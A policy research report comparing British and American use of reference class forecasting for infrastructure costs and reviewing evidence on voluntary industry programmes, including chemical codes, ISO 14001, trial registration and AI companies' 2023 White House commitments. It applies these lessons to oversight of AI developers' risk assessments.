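The consultancy recommends using British figures for the cost of British roads, because most of its statistical tests showed that British roads differed from roads elsewhere. It recommends worldwide figures for rail, because it had data on only 18 British railways.

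The drop in the rail uplift from 40% to 19% does not show that railway planners became more realistic. Oxford Global Projects removed any contingency, the allowance for unforeseen costs, from the original estimates before calculating overruns, whereas Flyvbjerg did not know how much contingency the estimates in the 2004 data contained. The sample also grew from 46 railways to 355.

The safer budget is much larger earlier in planning. When a British road is still an outline proposal, limiting the risk of overrun to 20% takes an uplift of 98%, which would nearly double the council's £100 million. The uplift for a 50% risk is 18% at every stage of planning. Oxford Global Projects suggests that planners stick close to their first estimate on a typical project, but that a minority of projects change so much that the early estimate becomes almost useless.

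A council that budgets for a 50% risk of overrun is using the median, which doesn't reflect how large the worst overruns are. In the worldwide data, the median road overrun is 16% but the average is 22%, because a few roads had very large overruns. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), a check of the update done at the department's request, recommends using the average to set contingencies. Some projects would still exceed their budgets, but a department funding many of them should stay within its total budget.

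The official uplifts for roads at the time of that review were 44% at the first stage, 15% at the second and 3% at final approval. The 3% can't be compared directly with the 22%, because planners applied it to an estimate that already included the average cost of the risks they had identified. An uplift is therefore meaningful only with a description of the estimate it applies to.

### How Britain came to require the correction

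The British Treasury had past projects studied before it required corrections for optimistic forecasts. In October 2001, Treasury minister Andrew Smith told Parliament that the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald was assessing cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls in major public procurement over 20 years. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the study covered defence, energy, health, IT, prisons and transport.

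By Park's account, Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) covered 50 projects and found that capital costs had exceeded estimates by 38% on average. The average overrun was 47% for the 39 projects the government procured traditionally and 1% for the 11 in which private investors carried part of the risk.

The Treasury then rewrote *The Green Book*, its manual for judging spending proposals. The new edition included "for the first time, an explicit adjustment procedure" for optimism. Each department was supposed to base its adjustment on its own past projects. A department without good data could use a percentage from the Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which took its figures from Mott MacDonald's review.

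Park dates Britain's mandate for reference class forecasting to 2003, slightly too early. The Treasury's 2003 rule required an adjustment based on evidence, and Flyvbjerg's guidance brought the full method, with a distribution and a choice of risk, to transport planning in June 2004. Park puts the thresholds at £5 million for projects under the Department for Transport and £40 million for those under the Treasury. In Flyvbjerg's guidance, these are the thresholds at which a local transport scheme needed approval from the department and from the Treasury, respectively. A council that wanted the money therefore needed its estimate approved by officials who knew about the uplifts.

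Ten years later, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) described unrealistic expectations as a particularly persistent problem, even though public managers recognised it and the Treasury's guidance covered it. The auditors, who examine government spending for Parliament, named project complexity and whether an organisation's culture encourages challenge among the contributing factors, and an uplift does little to change either.

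The rule has nevertheless lasted. In January 2025 the government began reviewing the manual, mainly because regional leaders thought it held back investment outside London and the south-east. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) listed six problems, including too much reliance on the ratio of benefits to costs, guidance that was too long, and secrecy about business cases, the documents in which departments justify a project. None of the six concerned optimism bias. The new edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), is more than 40% shorter but still states that practitioners "must account for optimism bias".

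The old percentages have lasted too. In June 2026, HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) took an unusual civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million and added 66%, the upper figure from the 2002 review, to reach £166 million. The planners then find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to eliminate it. This raises the project's cost to £110 million but allows them to cut the adjustment from £66 million to £36 million. The total falls to £146 million, so the rule gives planners a reason to look for risks.

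British departments must make the correction because they have to follow the Green Book when they propose significant spending. But the 2025 review states that the manual is not a test that projects must pass. Ministers can still approve a project that looks poor after the correction, and they do so with a more realistic figure. HM Treasury's one-year progress report, *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), confirms that since the review the government has begun to publish the business cases for major projects consistently.

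### What the American recommendation changed

The American Planning Association's 2005 statement, which Park quotes, "encourages planners to use reference class forecasting in addition to traditional methods". It also warns them never to rely solely on civil engineering technology for forecasts. The statement was only a recommendation, because planners faced no penalty for ignoring it.

US practice does not seem to have changed much. In 2021 Park reported that the method had yet to catch on in the United States. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and named nine countries whose governments had required it or tried it on individual projects. The United States was not among them, but this is weak evidence that nothing has changed, since the list may be incomplete.

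American forecasts were still subject to federal rules, though. Federal law requires a financial plan for transport projects that receive federal aid and cost at least $100 million, and for projects with certain federal infrastructure loans. Federal officials must approve the plan before they release construction money. The American standard for staying within budget is also stricter on paper than the British one. According to Park, the US Department of Transportation requires at least 70% certainty that a project will stay within its budget, whereas the British department bases its decisions on 50%.

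The 68 American projects in Park's sample all used a different method, Monte Carlo simulation. The project team gives a cost range for each uncertain item, such as land or steel, and a computer picks a value from each range and adds the values up. After thousands of repetitions, the team picks the budget that was sufficient in 70% of them. The calculation is sound, but the ranges depend on the team's assumptions. If every range is a little too low, the computer will produce a precise but overly optimistic budget.

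### Did other countries follow Britain?

Park lists the European Union, Denmark, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands as having followed Britain's mandate, but this probably overstates how far the mandate spread.

Cantarelli and colleagues, who cite Park among their sources, describe more limited adoption. They identify Denmark as the one country that quickly followed Britain in making the method compulsory. Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa used it on individual projects. They do not list the European Union as a user. Using the method on individual projects is different from requiring it for all of them, so only Denmark is a reasonably safe example of a second mandate.

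British rules may have spread abroad in a looser form. The Treasury's 2025 review says many countries use the Green Book in their own appraisal systems, but does not name them or say whether they kept the optimism correction. The manual's use within the United Kingdom is better documented, and much of it is tied to central government funding. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, many English local authorities require it in their own procedures, and charities may have to follow it when they bid for central government money.

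### Why the two countries differed

Two countries are too few to isolate a single cause, but they are enough to weaken some of the usual explanations.

The power to refuse funding made a mandate possible in both countries, but only the British funder used it to make project sponsors compare their estimates with past projects. The most obvious explanation for the difference is that a finance ministry, unlike a professional association, can refuse to pay, and the British approval thresholds fit this well. But federal officials in Washington could also refuse money, and they used that power to demand a financial plan and 70% certainty rather than a comparison with past projects.

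Planners in both countries had a motive to resist corrections. Flyvbjerg's analysis of British transport planning found that few of the people involved had any direct interest in avoiding optimism. This helps explain why a recommendation achieved so little in the United States, where the association was asking planners to make their own projects look more expensive while rival projects kept their low estimates. The British Treasury, however, had a reason to want higher estimates because it would have to cover overruns.

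A lack of data does not convincingly explain the difference, at least for roads. Flyvbjerg's 2004 sample included American roads, and its British roads did not differ significantly from the foreign ones, so American planners could have used the published uplifts as a rough guide. For railways, the British relied on foreign data, because only three of the 46 projects were British. The Treasury had the advantage of an official table of the data, so planners could comply by looking up a percentage.

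The federal system might matter more. According to Park, the federal government requires a financial plan for a state's project only if the project takes federal aid or a federal loan. That could explain why no single rule covered every American project, but not why the federal rule for the largest projects left out reference class forecasting.

The Americans may also have thought they had already solved the problem, since they had a recognised way of calculating uncertainty and a stricter target than the British. The planning association itself proposed the new method only as an addition to existing ones. This is a conjecture, but it would explain federal officials' behaviour better than a lack of power or data does.

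### Have the forecasts improved?

Park's study is the main attempt to measure the effect of the British rule. It covers 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that finished before 2019. Their average cost overrun was 5%, compared with the 38% that Mott MacDonald had found.

Part of that fall comes from measuring the overrun against a larger budget. If a road estimated at £100 million ends up costing £120 million, the overrun is 20% without an uplift. With a 15% uplift, the budget is £115 million and the overrun is about 4%, although the road costs the same. The method makes forecasts more accurate, which helps a government choose between projects, but it does not make construction cheaper.

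The two groups of projects also differ. Mott MacDonald's 50 projects came from several sectors, including defence and IT, while Park's were all in transport. Park could not rebuild the earlier group because British departments had discarded the records. The later group leaves out cancelled projects and those still under construction, which probably include some of the worst. For these reasons, comparing 38% with 5% almost certainly exaggerates the effect.

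The comparison with the United States deals with some of these problems, because general improvements in construction or software should have helped both countries.

| | Britain (39 projects) | United States (68 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that did | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Average overrun if Britain had also budgeted for 70% | −4.7% | 7.7% |

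American projects missed their target by 17 percentage points, and British projects beat theirs by 12. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American level of certainty, the difference in average overruns was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Among roads alone, which made up most of the sample, the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.09). Results also varied widely, with one British project costing 176% more than its budget and another 58% less.

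The results give some support to Kahneman's view that the method works even where planners distort their figures. Average overruns fell from 47% to 4% on traditional projects, where planners have most to gain from a low estimate, but rose from 1% to 9% on privately financed ones. According to Park, private investors had little reason to distort their forecasts, so there was little to correct. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the private group had only 11 projects before the rule and eight after it, and nobody measured motives.

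Other research mostly favours reference class forecasting. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Bayram and Al-Jibouri of 420 finished buildings in Turkey. The method gave the most accurate results early in a project, but other statistical methods did better after the design stage. Fridgeirsson found no clear reason to adopt it in Iceland, perhaps because Icelandic transport forecasts were already fairly accurate. Park points out that many studies apply the method to projects that are already complete. Such studies can show that the statistics work, but not how planners behave when they know someone will adjust their figures.

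A more convincing test would check how well the 2004 uplifts predicted the costs of later projects. De Reyck and colleagues asked for this kind of comparison in 2021. They considered the 2020 update rigorous overall but could not repeat its calculations because the data were confidential. They also asked Oxford Global Projects to test its figures on projects it had not used to calculate them.

### Objections to the method

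Love, Ika and other researchers attribute overruns mostly to complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error rather than bias, and point out that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. If they are right, the uplift may still improve forecasts, since it does not depend on why past projects overran, but it would not help planners understand the causes. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question far from settled, and cite more recent work that attributes overruns to both bias and error.

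A more practical worry is that a project team has less reason to control costs if it knows its budget includes an extra 32%. Flyvbjerg raised this in 2004 and proposed that local authorities should pay part of any overrun. The current Green Book tells departments to use the contingency to work out how much to hold in reserve, and in most cases not to hand it to the project.

Councils can also submit lower estimates if they expect the department to add 15%. The resulting larger overruns would eventually show up in the reference class, but a road can take ten years to finish. Flyvbjerg therefore recommended independent appraisal, with some means of enforcement, alongside the uplifts.

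The data may understate cost overruns. Flyvbjerg could use only projects whose managers had released cost figures, and he suspected that managers with bad records were less likely to release them. The guidance therefore concludes that its uplifts are on the low side.

### What AI developers could borrow

A company assessing the risks of its own model is much like a council appraising its own road. In both cases, the staff know the details, may sincerely believe their project is different, and work for an organisation that would benefit from a favourable answer. British experience suggests that urging them to be more realistic achieves little unless someone who can refuse approval compares their answer with the record of past projects.

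A useful record could exist for some AI risks, because developers release models often and outsiders regularly try to get around the safeguards. Suppose that outsiders had succeeded within a month of release for 14 of the last 20 models. A company that put the chance at 5% for its next model would have to explain what it had changed. A regulator could also check forecasts against how often users discovered dangerous abilities that a company's tests had missed. The forecasts would need to be specific enough to turn out wrong. The older models would also have to be similar enough to the new one, which is harder to achieve in AI than in road building because the technology changes so quickly.

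The method fails for the gravest risks. Planners can compare a finished road's final cost with the forecast, but releasing a model does not show how close it came to helping someone start a pandemic. Suppose developers had released 50 comparable models without a catastrophe. An uplift calculated from that record would be zero. But if each release carried an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 50 releases, so the record could not rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. The Green Book acknowledges a similar limit for public spending, warning that the figures planners normally use to express uncertainty often fail to capture rare and extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic.

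Even for the more common AI failures, someone would have to collect the cases. British planners could look up an uplift because the government had paid for a study of past projects and had its own files. AI developers would have to supply much of the evidence themselves, and those with the worst results have the same reason to withhold it as the road managers Flyvbjerg suspected of withholding theirs.

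## When have voluntary programmes changed behaviour in other industries?

Chemical companies, factory owners and medical researchers have faced voluntary rules. Scholars had data on thousands of plants and trials, so they could measure the rules' effects, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. The results varied widely. American chemical companies that adopted their industry's code cut pollution no faster than those that did not. Factories certified to an international environmental standard seem to have broken clean-air rules less often. The number of clinical trials in a public register rose by 73% in under five months, around the date when leading medical journals stopped accepting unregistered trials.

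### Why companies join, and why some then cheat

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat voluntary programmes as clubs, an idea they take from the economist James Buchanan. A member takes on extra work that benefits the public, such as testing its products more thoroughly. In return it can use the club's good name, which non-members cannot. A company could take the same precautions alone, but customers and regulators see little of its operations and would have to take its word. The name is most valuable when some companies lack it, because customers can't use it to distinguish between companies if they all have it.

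A shared reputation gives companies a reason to join, but it also gives members a reason to free-ride by enjoying the reputation without doing the work. If outsiders can't tell a diligent member from a lazy one, both get the same credit. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe such a programme as a possible "smoke screen". Members with poor records look like everyone else, and after an accident they can point to their membership as evidence that they took care. Companies that don't join can free-ride too. In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Nash notes that non-members enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying.

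A simple rule shows when a company would do the work. It carries out an assessment if

market benefit + chance of getting caught × loss when caught > cost

Suppose an assessment costs a company 5 million dollars and brings in 1 million in extra sales, and the company would lose 20 million if someone discovered it had skipped the assessment. If the chance of discovery is 10%, doing the assessment avoids an expected loss of 2 million. With the extra sales, the total benefit is 3 million, which is less than the cost, so the company skips it. At a 30% chance, the benefit is 7 million, so the company does the assessment. The benefit equals the cost at 20%.

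The extra sales count only if the company has to do the assessment to get them. If customers give the same credit to every company that signs a pledge, a company gets those sales either way, and it will do the assessment only if the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. A larger loss from discovery can make up for weak checking. If discovery would cost 40 million, the company in the original example would comply at any chance above 10%. The rule assumes that managers know these numbers and weigh them calmly, which is optimistic in a new industry.

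### What rivals do

The rule covers one company alone, but the value of a shared reputation depends on what other companies do. Suppose there are only two AI developers and testing costs each of them 5. Every developer that tests improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 4 to each of them. If both test, each gains 8 and pays 5, for a net gain of 3. A developer that skips the tests while its rival does them gains 4 and pays nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

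Now suppose that a scandal at either developer would ruin the reputation of both. They are then in an assurance game, where reputation is worth 8 to each if both test and nothing if either skips testing.

| What happens | Result for one developer in the prisoner's dilemma | Result for one developer in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 | 3 |
| It tests and its rival skips | −1 | −5 |
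| It skips and its rival tests | 4 | 0 |
| Both skip | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 1 more by skipping testing than by testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip and get nothing, although each would get 3 if both tested. Promises and meetings do not change this, but an expected penalty above 1 for skipping would.

In the assurance game, a developer wants to run tests if its rival will run them too. Testing is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of its rival testing is above 62.5%, because at that chance the expected benefit, 8 × 0.625, equals the tests' cost of 5. Nobody has to be punished, but each developer needs good reason to trust the other. That trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. If ten developers shared a reputation that any one of them could ruin, each would have to be about 95% sure that each of the others would test.

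Outside audits can help in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma they make it possible to penalise a developer that skips risk assessment, and in the assurance game they reassure each developer that the others are doing it. Potoski and Prakash suspect that audits work partly through reassurance, since members are more willing to protect a club's reputation if they believe the other members are doing so.

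### The selection problem

Companies choose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members before joining. Suppose careful factories break a pollution rule 5% of the time and careless ones 15%. If only the careful ones join a programme, members will break the rule 10 percentage points less often than non-members even if the programme changed nothing. Conversely, if the worst polluters join to deflect criticism, a programme that reduces their pollution may look ineffective.

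Researchers can partly correct for this problem by adjusting for companies' earlier records, or by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined. They can also look for an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company joins but has no other influence on the outcome. None of these methods is as reliable as assigning companies to the programme at random, and the studies below reach different answers partly because they handle the problem differently.

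### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so a careful company suffered for its rivals' accidents. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with a code called Responsible Care.

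Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. King and Lenox point out, for example, that a company could have met the requirement for "ongoing" reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year and sent the result to the association. No outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

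King and Lenox could test the code because US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then calculated each plant's expected pollution from its size and industry, and measured how far its actual pollution was above or below that.

Large, well-known companies were more likely to be members, as the club explanation predicts. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business.

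Each year, members improved by 0.045 less than comparable non-members on King and Lenox's scale, about a ninth of a standard deviation. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That comparison is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Together, the results show no visible benefit from the code and only thin evidence of harm.

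The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. A study of members alone could have made the code look successful. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's view that the industry had improved mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

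One objection is that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their pollution more honestly than other firms, and that they may have had fewer easy improvements left to make. King and Lenox reply that comparing each firm with itself over time removes any such bias that stays constant, and that this comparison also showed no benefit from membership. They concede that their model explains only a small part of the variation between firms, and that members might have done better on things the study did not measure, such as workplace accidents.

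Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem more directly by using two sets of instrumental variables and a panel of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their results were worse for the code, with membership raising a plant's pollution intensity by 15.1%.

### Did outside checks rescue the code?

According to the Duke Chronicle, the industry responded in 2002 that the programme had changed. It said a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required all members to be certified by outside auditors. King and Lenox had recommended outside checks, so this requirement was a good test of their diagnosis.

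Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. The average effect was also statistically insignificant. These results do not rule out a modest benefit, or a larger one at some plants, but a dramatic improvement would probably have shown up.

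It is unclear why certification did so little. The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. The original code told companies how to organise their environmental work but did not specify what results to achieve. If the new system did much the same, a plant could pass its audit and pollute as before. Audits also have little effect unless a bad finding harms the company. Under the decision rule, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 100% makes almost no difference if the loss is close to zero.

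King still considers impartial checks important, and argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine them with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. He also cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise, which is hard to reconcile with the studies of certification.

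The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members over the same years, nobody can tell how much of the reduction the programme caused.

National chemical associations also applied Responsible Care differently. *Voluntary Codes*, a study of private rule-making, notes that many did not make it a condition of membership. Counting the countries with the programme would therefore overstate how many companies had taken on its obligations.

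King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's code with the American nuclear industry's, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute had twice shared its assessment with the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator may not be the only reason its code succeeded.

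### ISO 14001: a certificate from an outside auditor

The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, launched the environmental management standard ISO 14001 in 1996. The same organisation also publishes ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. To qualify for ISO 14001, a plant must review its effect on the environment, draw up a plan, give named staff responsibility for it and set up a way to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. A plant may declare that it meets the standard, but the organisation strongly encourages outside certification, which involves an annual audit. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

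Potoski and Prakash asked whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. They studied 3,709 US plants subject to clean-air rules, 151 of them certified by December 2001, and measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that regulators listed each plant as out of compliance.

Because plants chose whether to join, the researchers first estimated how likely each one was to do so, given its earlier compliance, pollution, size and number of inspections. Plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, and those that had always or never complied were the least likely. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that certification cut the time a plant spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they round to about 25 days a year. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1 to 14 points.

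The result depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a difference of four days a year. The rest of the effect comes from the model's estimate that the certified plants would have done worse than average without certification. The raw figures are also slightly doubtful, because the paper gives 11.4% as the average for all plants, which is too low if the uncertified plants, 96% of the total, averaged 12.5%.

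The adjustment depends on the researchers' assumption that a plant's pollution affects its legal compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. They argue that this is reasonable because clean-air rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork, not amounts of pollution. They also report similar results from several other statistical models, including simpler ones. That is reassuring, but they acknowledge that none of the models can account for other voluntary programmes the plants had joined. Some plants may also have received their certificates partway through the two years, so part of their compliance record could predate the certificate.

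Potoski and Prakash have no direct evidence of why ISO 14001 worked. They suggest that its good name makes costly improvements worthwhile, and that its management system helps plants that break rules out of ignorance. They think outside audits address deliberate shirking, a point that the regulators and managers they interviewed made repeatedly. The audit explanation was reasonable in 2005, before anyone could study certification under Responsible Care. The later null results for that certification weaken it, though the comparison is imperfect because the ISO 14001 studies measured legal compliance and the Responsible Care studies measured pollution and accidents. A plant can stay within the law by filing its reports on time and maintaining its filters, tasks well suited to a management system.

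In their later work *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski conclude that plants certified to the standard comply better and pollute less on average. But Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect depends on how strict a country's environmental rules are. A result from American factories, which already faced inspectors and fines, may therefore not hold elsewhere.

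### How trade carried the standard abroad

In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) followed 108 countries over seven years. They found that trade encouraged companies to adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, if companies in their country's main export markets had already adopted it. This effect works against the one critics of globalisation expected, which was that trade would weaken environmental standards as countries competed to be the cheapest place to manufacture.

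A parts manufacturer in Mexico, for example, may gain little from a certificate at home, but if it sells to customers abroad who know and expect the standard, the certificate helps it keep their business. Ford went further and required its suppliers to obtain one, which made the standard mandatory for them even though it was voluntary in law. This pressure is absent in countries whose customers have never asked for the standard.

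The study counted certificates, so it shows where the standard spread but not whether factories became cleaner. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2023) pooled the published research on exporters and found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Exports therefore probably have less influence than the published research suggests.

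### Clinical trials: no registration, no publication

To register a clinical trial, researchers enter its design in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins. If the treatment fails and they never publish, other doctors can still see that the trial took place. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, an article on the work of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, people had argued in medical journals about unpublished trials for more than thirty years.

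In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *BMJ*, announced that its journals would consider a trial that began after 1 July 2005 for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. Drug companies and researchers resisted at first because they feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition (Bhatt, 2008, *Registration of clinical trials*).

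*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted the entries in the main American register before and after the deadline. Between 20 May and 11 October, the total rose from 13,153 to 22,714, and the number of organisations registering trials almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969. The sharpest rise was among universities, foundations and similar bodies, whose registered trials of treatments rose from 273 to 4,825.

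The decision rule explains why the journals had so much influence. Registering a trial takes little effort, since it means filling in an online form. An editor can check a registration number in minutes, so a researcher who hasn't registered is likely to be caught if editors check. And a researcher who can't publish in a leading journal may lose a promotion or a grant.

Zarin and colleagues had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the jump in registrations. A US law already required registration of trials that tested drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions under a federal permit. But 45% of the trials that companies added over the summer did not need such a permit, compared with 4% of those they had registered by May, so the law can't explain much of the increase. Drug scandals are a more serious rival explanation. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx at about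 the time of the editors' announcement, and members of Congress then proposed fines of up to $10,000 a day for unregistered trials, according to the medical news site MDedge. Their bills did not pass. Public anger probably made companies more cooperative, but registrations peaked in the weeks around the journals' deadline, and over half of the new university and foundation trials took place outside the United States, where the bills posed little threat.

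Japan had a similar peak in September 2005. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese register, found that registrations then fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. Some decline was inevitable, since the deadline had forced researchers to register years of existing trials at once. From April 2007 the health ministry made registration a condition of its research grants, but registrations began to rise only in mid-2008, slowly at first and then steadily from April 2009. The journals' rule evidently did not make registration routine in Japan within its first few years.

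### What the registers left out

Many of the new entries lacked important details. A trial's primary outcome is the main result it sets out to measure, such as deaths within 180 days. Researchers who leave it vague can later choose whichever result looks best. Zarin and colleagues found that companies had left this field blank in 24% of the trials they registered over the summer. In May, 91% of Merck's drug and vaccine entries also used a vague description instead of a name or serial number, although the company had corrected nearly all of them by October.

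Registration became normal, but gaps remained even in leading journals. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading journals were unregistered. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found that 10% were unregistered in a later sample of 486 trials from prominent specialty journals. The samples differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The journals were also not solely responsible for it, because a 2007 US law required registration of many trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.

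The timing of registration has improved more slowly. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) traced 176 trials that researchers had submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without properly registering them in advance. Researchers had registered most of them late, typically by about six months, and had not registered 13% at all. *The BMJ* published one and other journals published 154, so 88% were eventually published. Of the published trials, 62% were in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule, and only 15% of the published papers openly disclosed the registration problem.

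The study covered trials that *BMJ* editors had already flagged, so it cannot show how common late registration is. It does show that registering late had little consequence for the researchers. After one journal's editors noticed the breach and rejected the paper, another journal with the same stated policy accepted it. The editors' committee cannot check whether journals apply the rule, and in April 2025 it stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to follow it because of doubts about the list's accuracy.

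Asking researchers did not solve the problem either. From 2021 the *BMJ* asked on its submission form whether researchers had registered their trial in advance. Of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 wrongly said yes, though some may have misunderstood the question. Blanco and colleagues recommend that every paper print the date of registration next to the date the first patient enrolled, so that editors and readers can compare them.

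## What came of AI companies' promises to the White House?

Leading AI companies have twice promised the White House to check their models for danger, under President Biden in 2023 and under President Trump in 2026. Neither promise carried a legal penalty for breaking it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found public evidence that the average company was keeping about half of its 2023 promises by the end of 2024. The 2026 round is too recent to assess, but unlike the first round, it has deadlines and calls for outside auditors.

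### The eight commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet that the Biden-Harris Administration published that day lists eight commitments. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks
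- share information about managing risks with one another, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated content
- publicly report what their systems can and cannot do and how people should and should not use them
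- give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

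Wang and colleagues point out that the July text covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. Under a literal reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised nothing about its new models. The September text closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House assigned no one to monitor the companies and set no deadlines. In its fact sheet, the administration promised only to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The companies were supposed to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. When Trump revoked Biden's binding executive order on AI in 2025, he left the voluntary commitments in place.

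The administration had also consulted 20 governments about the commitments, including those of Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The idea could have spread abroad this way, but the consultations do not show that any of those governments copied it.

### How researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to check whether the companies had kept them. The commitment on testing, for example, became three questions: whether the company had its own staff attack its models, whether it organised outsiders to do so, and whether the attacks covered every kind of risk named in the text. The researchers scored each of the 16 companies on all 30 questions, for a total of 480 scores.

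A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. They call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores. The researchers blame much of the difficulty in scoring on vague commitments, such as "protecting children", which don't make clear what a company has to do.

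The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and similar tools | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
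| Testing by attackers, inside and outside the company | 35% |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% |
| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The high score for watermarking is misleading. Half the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and the researchers generally gave such companies the points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

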